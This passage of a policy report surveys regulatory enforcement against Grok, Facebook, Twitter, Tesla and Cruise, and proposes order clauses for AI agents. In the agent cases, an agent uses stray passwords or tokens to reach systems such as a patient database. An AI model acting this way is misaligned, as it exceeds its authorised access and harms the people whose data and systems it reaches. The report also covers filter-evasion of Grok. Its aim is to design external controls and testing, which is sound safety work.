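In April 2026, Italy's competition authority closed cases against DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Scaleup, which runs the chatbot service NOVA AI. The cases concerned the risk that false answers would mislead consumers. PYMNTS's *Italy Ends AI Investigations After Firms Agree to User Transparency Measures* (2026) reports that all three companies agreed to add permanent warnings to their chatbots and fuller explanations to their websites and apps. Scaleup also agreed to make clear that NOVA passes questions to other companies' chatbots and does not combine their answers.

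These warnings are specific and easy to see, but they count as level 1 because they are notices. DeepSeek also promised to invest more in reducing false answers, which could improve the model, but an outsider can't easily check whether the model has improved. A specific demand can limit what an authority gets, because a company that has promised a warning can keep its promise without making its answers more accurate.

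### Grok's image filters

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The lab xAI, which SpaceX now owns, develops Grok.

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same that weekend (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X the following Monday. That Wednesday, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the measures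 applied to all users, including paying subscribers.

The change came four days after the first block, amid worldwide outrage, so nobody can tell how much the blocks contributed.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States then tested the chatbot. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the people in sexualised or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. If Grok's behaviour had not changed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the test is weak evidence of improvement.

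ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time. Effective filters therefore existed, and three of xAI's competitors were using them.

Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private conversations. The reporters did not test Grok in Indonesia or Malaysia, where the filters may have worked better because X had promised extra restrictions in places where such images were illegal.

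*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's analysis of content that people made with Grok in mid-January. The great majority of it showed nudity or sexual activity, which also suggests that problems continued. But the analysis is a poor measure of the new filter, because Grok had a mode intended for adult content and many of the images may not have shown real people.

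Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials met X representatives to review the safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*. The title of Engadget's *Malaysia lifts ban on Grok after taking X at its word* suggests that the authorities relied on the company's assurances. Four days after the block was lifted, the Reuters reporters began their second round. Indonesia restored access around the end of the month, after X committed to improving its compliance, and described the decision as conditional and under strict supervision, according to Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

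A Dutch court relied on a test of Grok when it rejected xAI's argument that the company had already taken measures. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, an organisation that works against online sexual abuse, had sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Shortly before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to produce a video of a nude person, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*.

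On 26 March, the court ordered the companies to stop generating such images of people in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok while people could still use it to make them. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so it would stop growing after 100 days. The court had seen a demonstration that the filter failed, but as proof of the repair it required only that X and xAI explain to Offlimits in writing how they had complied.

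In June, *WIRED* found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. Users described what they wanted in veiled terms, and the filter let the requests through. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. In May, SpaceX told investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok. The maximum Dutch penalty is about 2% of that sum.

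Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had announced a decision on Grok by early December 2026. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that it had misled consumers about Grok's safety, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Vergnolle examined the three yearly risk reports that X had published under the EU's Digital Services Act and found no assessment of Grok. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

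Grok is the closest of these cases to the forecasting question, because a frontier lab faced suspensions over a specific failure and outsiders then tested the fix. Grok reached level 2 within days, but the January tests showed that it had not reached level 3, and evidence from June suggests that the filter was still unreliable.

### Quick changes and working safeguards

Ofcom's investigation also produced a much faster and apparently more complete fix. Officials noticed that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X changed its systems immediately when Ofcom raised the problem, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case. This happened without a fine or a block. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) reported that a pornography provider had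 introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £700,000 for not having them and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information.

| Product | What the authority wanted | Service blocked? | Time until a visible change | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cookie banner | Refusing as easy as accepting | No | 16 weeks | 2 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Age screen, objection form, information | Yes | 4 weeks | 2 |
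| Replika | Age check | Yes | Unclear | 2, failed the Garante's test |
| DeepSeek, Mistral AI and NOVA AI | Warnings to users | No | Agreed when the case closed | 1 |
| Grok's image editing | No sexualised images of real people | In two countries | 4 days | 2, failed Reuters' test |
| X's age checks | Closing a known gap | No | Immediate | 2 |
| Pornography site fined by Ofcom | Age checks | No | By the time of the fine | 2 |

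The table supports the idea's claim about specific, visible features better than its claim about blocking. ChatGPT and Grok changed sooner than Google's banner, which fits the idea that a block speeds up changes. But X repaired its age checks immediately without a block, and Grok's developer also faced public anger. Seven cases that attracted attention are also too few to estimate how many weeks a block saves.

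No product in the table reached level 3, partly because nobody had to pass a published test to get a service restored or a case closed. Ofcom's repair of the age checks may well work, but Ofcom did not publish how it tested them.

The same problem arises when an authority sets a target for something it can count. In October 2026, X met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspect content faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively the company removed illegal hate and terrorist content. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this result, because X could review reports faster without making better decisions.

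An order that an AI agent must ask before logging in to a new system would be like the order about cookie buttons. An official could check it in an afternoon, and a lab could probably comply within weeks. An order never to enter a system without authorisation would be more like the demand made of Grok, because the agent might obey in 50 trials and then use a password it came across in the next one. Testing for that need not take many people or requests. Nine reporters with 98 requests were enough to show that Grok's filter didn't work, and Malaysia could have run a similar test before it lifted the block.

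## What FTC orders changed inside companies

Reporters could test Grok themselves, but an authority that penalises a lab over agents running on the lab's own computers will depend largely on reports from the lab and its assessors. The FTC has relied on such reports about Google, Facebook and Twitter for more than a decade, and court filings and former employees have revealed some of what the reports missed.

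### Why the order matters more than the first fine

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can seek an order to stop the conduct, either from its own administrative judge or from a federal court, and most companies settle by accepting one. Some laws do allow a penalty for a first offence, and Disney paid $10 million in 2025 under one of them, the children's privacy law. But in an ordinary privacy case where customers have lost no money, the company almost never pays anything, according to *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018).

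Breaking an order can cost much more. *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), a decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, gives the maximum penalty at the time as $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. Inflation adjustments had raised this to $53,088 by 2025. To obtain a penalty from a company that breaks an FTC administrative order, the government doesn't have to prove that anybody suffered harm.

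Without an order, the imaginary lab in the economic analysis risked a fine only after an incident, and the fine had to exceed $3.3 billion before a $60 million safeguard was worth buying. If an order required the safeguard, and a yearly inspection had a 90% chance of revealing that it was missing, a yearly penalty above $67 million would be enough to make the lab buy it.

However, one continuing violation costs at most $19.4 million a year at the 2025 rate. A court would have to count about 1,260 separate violations to reach $67 million. Gray therefore thinks people often exaggerate the threat of huge penalties. Failing to make a supplier sign a privacy pledge, for example, is arguably a single violation.

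An order can also expose a company's rivals to penalties. If the FTC wins a contested case before its own judge, it can seek penalties from another company that knowingly does the same thing, although that company can still argue that the conduct was lawful. A consent order, which settles a case, doesn't give the FTC this power, so one lab's consent order might influence other labs but would not make them liable.

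### The assessments that Facebook passed

Facebook settled its first FTC case with an order in 2012. The FTC had alleged that Facebook let outside developers see information that users had restricted, and left photos accessible after people deleted their accounts. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to get users' express consent before sharing data beyond their settings. Facebook also had to block all access to a user's information within 30 days of the user deleting the account.

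Those last two duties applied to the running service. The order's broadest duty was to maintain a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and to have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. An early assessment found that the programme met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The accounting firm PwC gave Facebook another favourable assessment in April 2017. By then Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' data through another developer's personality quiz. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* says it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC. CPO Magazine counted 54 pages in PwC's report, 30 of which described how PwC had tested Facebook's privacy practices.

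Gray blames the type of assessment that Google and Facebook chose. It relies on "management assertions", in which the company states what its controls are and the assessor looks for evidence that they exist. Gray quotes a security specialist who compared this kind of certification to letting an athlete design the high-jump bar. Google's assessor checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. None of these checks would reveal a risk that Google had overlooked.

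Gray's paper also uses password security to distinguish assessments from audits. An assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. To test an AI agent the same way, an auditor could leave a stray password in a file and see whether the agent uses it.

Gray worked from public versions of the reports, which had large parts blacked out, so the assessors may have done more testing than she could see. But the 2017 result supports her criticism, as does the account of Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee whom she cites. In 2011 and 2012, he tried and failed to persuade senior executives to make more use of Facebook's contractual right to audit what developers did with users' data.

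In the same years, Ireland's data protection authority took a more specific approach and required Facebook to make 45 detailed privacy changes. In a cover letter to its first FTC assessment, Facebook said the Irish review had given its privacy work a "substantial boost". Facebook had reasons to flatter its regulator, but the Irish officials had at least examined the product themselves.

Facebook also interpreted its order as permitting existing practices. For a decade, some phone makers could retrieve data about users' friends, including friends who thought they had prohibited sharing with third parties. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook argued that the phone makers were "service providers", which the order exempted. A lab could use a similar exception to give an agent's outside contractors access that an order otherwise forbids.

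### The $5 billion settlement

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle allegations that it had broken the 2012 order. The government alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and about what it shared with third parties, and that its privacy programme was inadequate. It also alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for security and then used them for advertising.

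The new order, which took effect in April 2020, created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers to certify compliance every quarter. A false certification could expose them personally to civil or criminal penalties. This personal exposure partly addresses Arlen and Kraakman's point that managers do not directly bear the company's liability. But an executive can truthfully certify that the company has a programme without knowing whether a particular safeguard works.

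Some of the new duties applied to Facebook's software. The company had to encrypt passwords, scan its systems for unencrypted ones, and stop using phone numbers collected for security to advertise. It also had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release and document its decisions.

The order also stopped assessors from relying mainly on management's assertions. They had to collect evidence and run tests, and the FTC had to approve the choice of assessor. The consultancy Protiviti delivered the first report in July 2021. It found that the programme's "key foundational elements" were in place, but that its gaps and weaknesses required substantial further work and investment.

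Protiviti's assessment was much more critical than PwC's in 2017. The difference suggests that assessments can be useful when the assessor has to test the controls. But Protiviti was examining the first six months of a new and more demanding programme, when an assessor would expect to find gaps. The FTC blacked out most of the details, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the gaps were in software and how many in documents.

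### Safeguards that failed after Facebook announced them

In May 2023, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken both of the agency's orders against it. Two of the allegations concern controls that the company had told users about. Facebook announced one of them in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, saying that an app would stop receiving a user's private data if the user hadn't opened the app for 90 days. According to the FTC, some apps continued to receive the data until June 2020.

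The other case is Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13 that required parents to approve a child's contacts. If a child on an Android phone selected several contacts at once to start a group chat, the app didn't check whether those contacts were approved to talk to one another. Separate errors let adults' Messenger accounts add unapproved people to video calls. Facebook fixed one of these in January 2019, but another appeared that May and lasted until July.

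A published announcement of the 90-day rule would be level 1 on the four-level scale, and Messenger Kids' approval screen would be level 2. A level 3 test would have had to include group chats, a close variant of one-on-one chats. An AI agent might fail in the same way if its developers blocked it from opening a database directly but not from asking a second agent to open it.

Nearly all of this happened before the 2020 order, so it is evidence about the 2012 order. Evidence about the 2020 order is mixed. In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end face recognition on Facebook and delete more than a billion people's face templates. That was a large change, but Meta had also just paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the same technology. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews with AI. In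 most cases, a team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision. Meta said people would still review new and complex issues. Such a system could satisfy a duty to document reviews while doing little to find unexpected risks.

The FTC's 2023 proposal included a much stronger sanction, which would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until its assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This resembles the $5 billion halt that led the imaginary lab to buy its safeguard. However, Meta would have ended the halt by repairing its programme, so the effect would have depended on whether the assessor tested the products.

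Meta disputes the allegations and the FTC's authority to change the order. Meta (2024) argued that in a contested case the FTC can only prohibit conduct, not require a company to take positive steps. Courts refused to pause the FTC's proceeding in March 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024). The FTC rejected Meta's arguments about its authority in January 2025. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with the decision but with only part of its reasoning.

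Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that only his court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement. The changes the FTC proposed three and a half years ago still have not taken effect. Labs replace their models every few months, so a contested change to an order could take effect several model generations too late.

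### Twitter's order and Zatko's account

Twitter's first order, in 2011, followed two incidents in which hackers gained administrative control of the service. The 20-year order required a security programme, with outside assessments every other year for the first ten years. Twitter had a similar failure in July 2020, nine years into the order, when attackers tricked employees into giving them access to internal tools and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others.

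In 2019, Twitter admitted that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied to secure their accounts. Senator Markey's office says the FTC found that this violated the company's 2011 FTC order. In 2022, Twitter paid a $150 million penalty, about 3% of its previous year's revenue, and accepted a new order. The new order required Twitter to let users secure their accounts without a phone number, which is a visible product change.

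Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who ran Twitter's security from late 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022, alleged in a disclosure to federal agencies that Twitter had never complied with the FTC's 2011 order. He said that about half of Twitter's 500,000 servers ran outdated software and that about half of its employees had access to sensitive live systems. He also said that engineers often worked directly on those systems because Twitter lacked a proper separate environment for testing.

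Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. His dismissal gave him a motive to criticise the company, but the 2020 attack happened before he arrived. He told the Senate in September 2022 that the FTC let companies assess their own compliance, and that Twitter feared France's CNIL much more. He also said companies treated one-off fines as a cost of business and worried more about being forced to change how they operated.

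An FTC order can help employees resist a dangerous instruction even if the company's security is poor. In late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, he told staff to give outside journalists full access to its systems. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told Congress in 2024 that experienced security employees had prevented this by having an employee look up information for the journalists. The FTC credited the employees' concern about the order. This is one of the few documented cases in which an order seems to have changed who could access a live system.

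Twitter, now X Corp., wants to end its FTC order early. According to the FTC (2026), the company's petition argued that the order covers a company that no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the failures has left, and that compliance costs millions of dollars without serving a regulatory purpose. X wants the order to expire at the end of 2026 if the FTC won't cancel it. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that X also says the order blocks its AI work. Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, objects that a name change shouldn't release a company from its duties. Twelve states back the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026).

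### What privacy officers and engineers told researchers

Interview studies differ on how privacy enforcement affects companies. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. These officers said they had gained influence over company strategy, partly because of the FTC. Nobody could be certain what the agency would consider unfair, so executives needed someone who could predict it. Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches also got senior management's attention.

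For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, other product staff, lawyers and privacy staff. Many engineers had little contact with the privacy office. They often took privacy to mean giving users notice or encrypting data, and made other design decisions on their own. In later work, Waldman described companies whose compliance consisted largely of forms and checklists that rarely changed the design.

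The two accounts are compatible. A privacy officer can gain a larger budget, regular meetings with the board and a new review process, while an engineer sees only another form. The officers were also unusually successful, and people tend to describe their own work favourably. Waldman's engineers may have missed changes that the privacy office made before a project reached them. The engineers' accounts are closer to the relevant evidence, but they don't settle the matter because neither study tested the products.

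For AI agents, the person to ask would be the engineer who sets an agent's permissions. If an order leads a lab to appoint a head of agent safety but that engineer still gives agents the same access, the order has produced only level 1 changes.

### LabMD and the need for specific duties

The billing manager at LabMD, a medical testing company, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file of patients' personal information. After a long dispute, the FTC ordered LabMD to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

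*LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* struck down that order in June 2018 because the order did not tell the company what to stop doing. The court imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of breaking the order by omitting a security measure, x. Experts for the two sides would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed x, and the order would give the judge no way to decide who was right. If the judge required x anyway and it failed, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company's security.

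The court also described an order it could have accepted if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire. That order would have required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, replacing a policy that an employee had ignored with a technical control.

The LabMD decision put the enforceability of most of the FTC's existing data security settlements in doubt because their wording was similar to that of the LabMD order, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The decision binds only courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and a company that has agreed to an order has a weaker case for calling it vague. The government's 2019 case against Facebook still included a claim that the company's programme was not reasonably designed. Facebook settled, so no judge decided whether that claim was specific enough.

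The FTC told its staff to strengthen its orders, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*. Later orders specified measures such as access controls, encryption and software updates, required more evidence from assessors, and made senior executives responsible for compliance. They generally also kept the broad duty to run a security programme.

Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews help to explain a drawback of specific duties. If uncertainty about the FTC's expectations made privacy officers influential, executives given a precise list may complete it and ignore the officers' advice about everything else. But Krawiec's objection to cosmetic compliance is a reason to favour specific duties, because a vague duty lets the company decide what counts as a good programme. An FTC order on AI agents probably needs precise clauses for known dangers and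 a broader duty to look for others.

### Which clauses apply to a running system

The table separates technical or operational duties from duties to maintain programmes. It includes Meta's 2026 settlement with US states for comparison, although the FTC did not bring that case.

| Company | Duty | Does it bind a running system? |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Not use face recognition for security for five years | Yes, by keeping it off |
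| Rite Aid, 2023 | Delete the images collected and any models built from them | No, this is a single act |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Test any other automated biometric security system before use and every year, and stop using it if the risks cannot be controlled | Yes |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Run a data security programme, with outside assessments and a yearly certification by the chief executive | Only indirectly |
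| GoDaddy, 2025 | Require multi-factor authentication for staff and contractors who use its hosting tools | Yes |
| GoDaddy, 2025 | Encrypt connections to its programming interfaces | Yes |
| GoDaddy, 2025 | Run a security programme, with outside assessments every two years | Only indirectly |
| Disney, 2025 | Check that every video it puts on YouTube has the right children's label | Yes, through human review |
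| Meta, 2026 | Limit under-18s to two hours a day on its apps and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes |

The testing required of Rite Aid is the closest to what an AI agent would need, because the tests had to reproduce the conditions in which the company would use the system. That mattered because, according to the FTC, Rite Aid had never properly tested its face recognition for accuracy before using it in shops, where many of the images were poor.

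The order had little chance to show results. Rite Aid said it had stopped using face recognition more than three years before the settlement, so the ban only prevented the company from restarting the system. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025.

GoDaddy, which hosts websites, suffered several breaches between 2019 and 2022. It paid no fine because this was a first case, but its order specifies controls that an assessor can test. For example, an assessor could try to log in with only a password, which should fail every time. The duty to run a reasonable programme is harder to test, for the reasons the LabMD court gave.

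Disney can stop the reviews required by its FTC order if YouTube adopts age-verification technology that ensures compliance with the law, according to *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026). This kind of condition is useful when technology changes quickly. Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, sees it as an incentive to develop age-verification technology. The same leadership cancelled the order against Rytr, so its opposition to some AI orders doesn't rule out technical conditions in others.

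Meta's settlement with the states is more specific about the product than either of its FTC orders. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a few days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and accepted limits on the product, including a night-time block. A parent could check the block with a phone and a clock, if Meta knew the child's age. The states may have obtained so much because of the size of the payment and the prospect of a verdict, and the FTC rarely has that much leverage in a first case.

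### What a clause for AI agents could say

An order for a company whose agent had used a stray password could include the following terms:

1. The company must not run an agent that can connect to systems outside a written list for its task. A network control separate from the model must block every other connection.
2. The company must not let an agent use a password, token or key that the company did not assign to that task. A separate control must block the attempt and end the session within five seconds.
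3. Before the company changes an agent's model, tools or permissions, and at least every 90 days, a tester approved by the FTC must make 1,000 attempts to get the agent past these controls. The company must not see the test cases in advance.
4. If any attempt succeeds, the company must stop running that type of agent until it passes a new test.
5. The company must publish the method and results of each test within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
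6. The company may replace a control if the new one passes the same test.

In the hospital example, the first term would have kept the agent out of the patient database even if it had found a valid password. The second term would have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. A company could comply by keeping its credentials in a gateway that adds them to approved requests. The agent would never need to hold a credential, so the gateway could reject any that the agent supplied.

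The controls have to be separate from the model because tests of the model's behaviour leave too much uncertainty. If an agent passes 1,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.3% of similar trials. But if the company's agents came across 100,000 stray passwords a year, a failure rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 300 unauthorised logins. A working network block would stop those logins whatever the model did.

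The first two terms are prohibitions, which should make them easier to defend under the LabMD decision and against Meta's argument about the FTC's powers. Prohibitions could also increase the penalty. If the order forbids running an agent without the control, the government could argue that every session is a separate violation, and a busy deployer might run 1,260 sessions in an hour. A court could still impose much less than the maximum.

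The testing and publication duties would be more vulnerable in a contested case, because they require the company to act. The FTC could more easily obtain them in a settlement, where a lab might accept them to avoid a longer ban on its agents. The lab would probably object mainly to the delay. A lab that changed its agents' tools every week would spend much of its time waiting if each test took two days. The FTC could reduce this burden by exempting changes that only remove permissions, since those cannot give the agent access to anything new.

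A 20-year order would also outlast almost any control it required. In *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, a comment on X's petition, Villafranco (2026) criticises the FTC's 20-year default. Villafranco's law firm defends companies against the FTC, but the criticism has some merit for agents, whose tools may be unrecognisable in five years. The sixth term addresses this by borrowing from Disney's order. A lab could replace the list of permitted systems with a better control, but it would first have to show that the new control stopped the same attacks.

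## Vehicle recalls: enforcement that requires a repair

An FTC order often lets the company decide what to repair, but American vehicle law gives manufacturers less choice. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must fix the vehicles already on the road for free, whether or not it is also fined. Many of these repairs are now software updates sent over the internet, which makes them the closest precedent for correcting an AI agent already in use. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have all recalled driving software.

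### How a recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency looks for problems afterwards. A recall usually has six stages:

1. NHTSA or the company notices a pattern of failures. The agency collects complaints and, since 2021, mandatory reports of crashes involving automated driving. It can open a preliminary evaluation and then a more thorough engineering analysis.
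2. The company decides that its product has a safety defect. NHTSA can make this decision itself and order a recall, but companies nearly always act first, often under pressure.
3. Within five working days, the company files a report on the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to its decision and the planned remedy.
4. The company notifies owners and repairs the vehicle, replaces it or refunds the price.
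5. The company reports every quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy.
6. If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, which is an investigation into whether the remedy worked. It can then order the company to do more.

Fines mostly punish companies for delay or silence. Quartz reports that Waymo, in the case below, risked fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it did not answer NHTSA's questions promptly and fully.

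NHTSA does not need a rule against the particular failure to order a recall. In *United States v General Motors* (1975), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures that result from foreseeable misuse by owners.

Completion reports measure how many vehicles a remedy has reached. This matters for a faulty airbag, because owners have to visit a dealer and roughly a quarter of recalled vehicles never get the repair. An internet update can reach almost every car, but its benefit also depends on what it does there:

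share of all failures prevented = share of vehicles repaired × share of failures prevented in a repaired vehicle

If a new part reaches 70% of cars and prevents 95% of their failures, it prevents about 67% of all failures. A software update with a 99% completion rate prevents only about 30% of all failures if it prevents 30% of them in the cars it reaches.

### Tesla's update to two million cars

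Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 and analysed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489, for reasons such as too little evidence or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

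NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over. The agency began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in the update:

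- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two of Tesla's models.
- Closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts.
- Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- A one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.
- An optional setting that makes it more obvious when the driver has turned off the steering by accident.

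On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, including 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads, and five involved drivers who had accidentally turned off the steering while the cruise control kept running. The setting that addressed the last problem was off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could also change it while driving.

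NHTSA also tested updated cars with the driver-facing camera covered, and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had meanwhile released other updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads.

The 20 crashes alone do not show that the remedy failed, because Autopilot might have caused more without it. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update. The camera test is better evidence, although it covered only one condition. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

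NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 28 August 2024 to answer the last outstanding question. More than two years later, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion. The recall reached level 2 on the four-level scale because drivers could see the changes. But the one published test found no improvement in the timing of the warnings.

NHTSA has found it easier to finish cases about faults that engineers can measure, such as a voltage outside its correct range, than cases about driver attention, because nobody has defined how attentive a driver must be. In June 2026, it closed an investigation into the loss of power steering in about 376,000 Teslas. Quartz reports that Tesla had fixed the problem with a remote update that dealt with voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards.

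### Cruise: the suspension and the fines

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously injured.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said Cruise had shown them a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise insisted it had played the whole thing. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA.

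| Date | Event | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | None |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops driverless operations across the country | None |
| 7 November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision | None |
| November and December 2023 | The chief executive resigns, and Cruise dismisses nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff | None |
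| June 2024 | Settlement with California's utilities commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Consent order with NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Criminal settlement over a false report to NHTSA | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | None |

Cruise had taken its cars off the road, changed their software and replaced its leaders at least six months before it paid any of these fines. The three fines total about $2.1 million, which is less than GM expected to save each day by leaving the robotaxi business (more than $1 billion a year). All three were for what Cruise had told officials, and none was for dragging the pedestrian.

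The effect of the suspension is harder to separate from the effect of the publicity. The suspension made the dragging widely known, and Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars in other states, where California had no authority. Fear of further suspensions could explain that decision, but so could the loss of public trust. GM attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand the business and to growing competition. The suspension made both problems worse, because Cruise spent 2024 rebuilding while Waymo added passengers. But GM had already put more than $10 billion into Cruise and might eventually have given up even without the suspension.

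Cruise's experience fits the economic analysis, in which a halt could make a safeguard worth its cost when a fine could not. It also shows that a company may respond to a long halt by closing the business. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but the company never resumed driverless passenger service, so there is no evidence from the road that the fix works. The response therefore stays at level 2.

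### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has filed at least seven software recalls since 2024. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can install an update or restrict where the cars drive without asking customers.

| Filed | Failure | What Waymo had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hitting a pickup truck that was under tow | Updated the software |
| June 2024 | Hitting a utility pole | Updated the software |
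| May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | Updated the software |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Updated the software |
| May 2026 | Driving into floodwater | Restricted driving in bad weather and updated maps |
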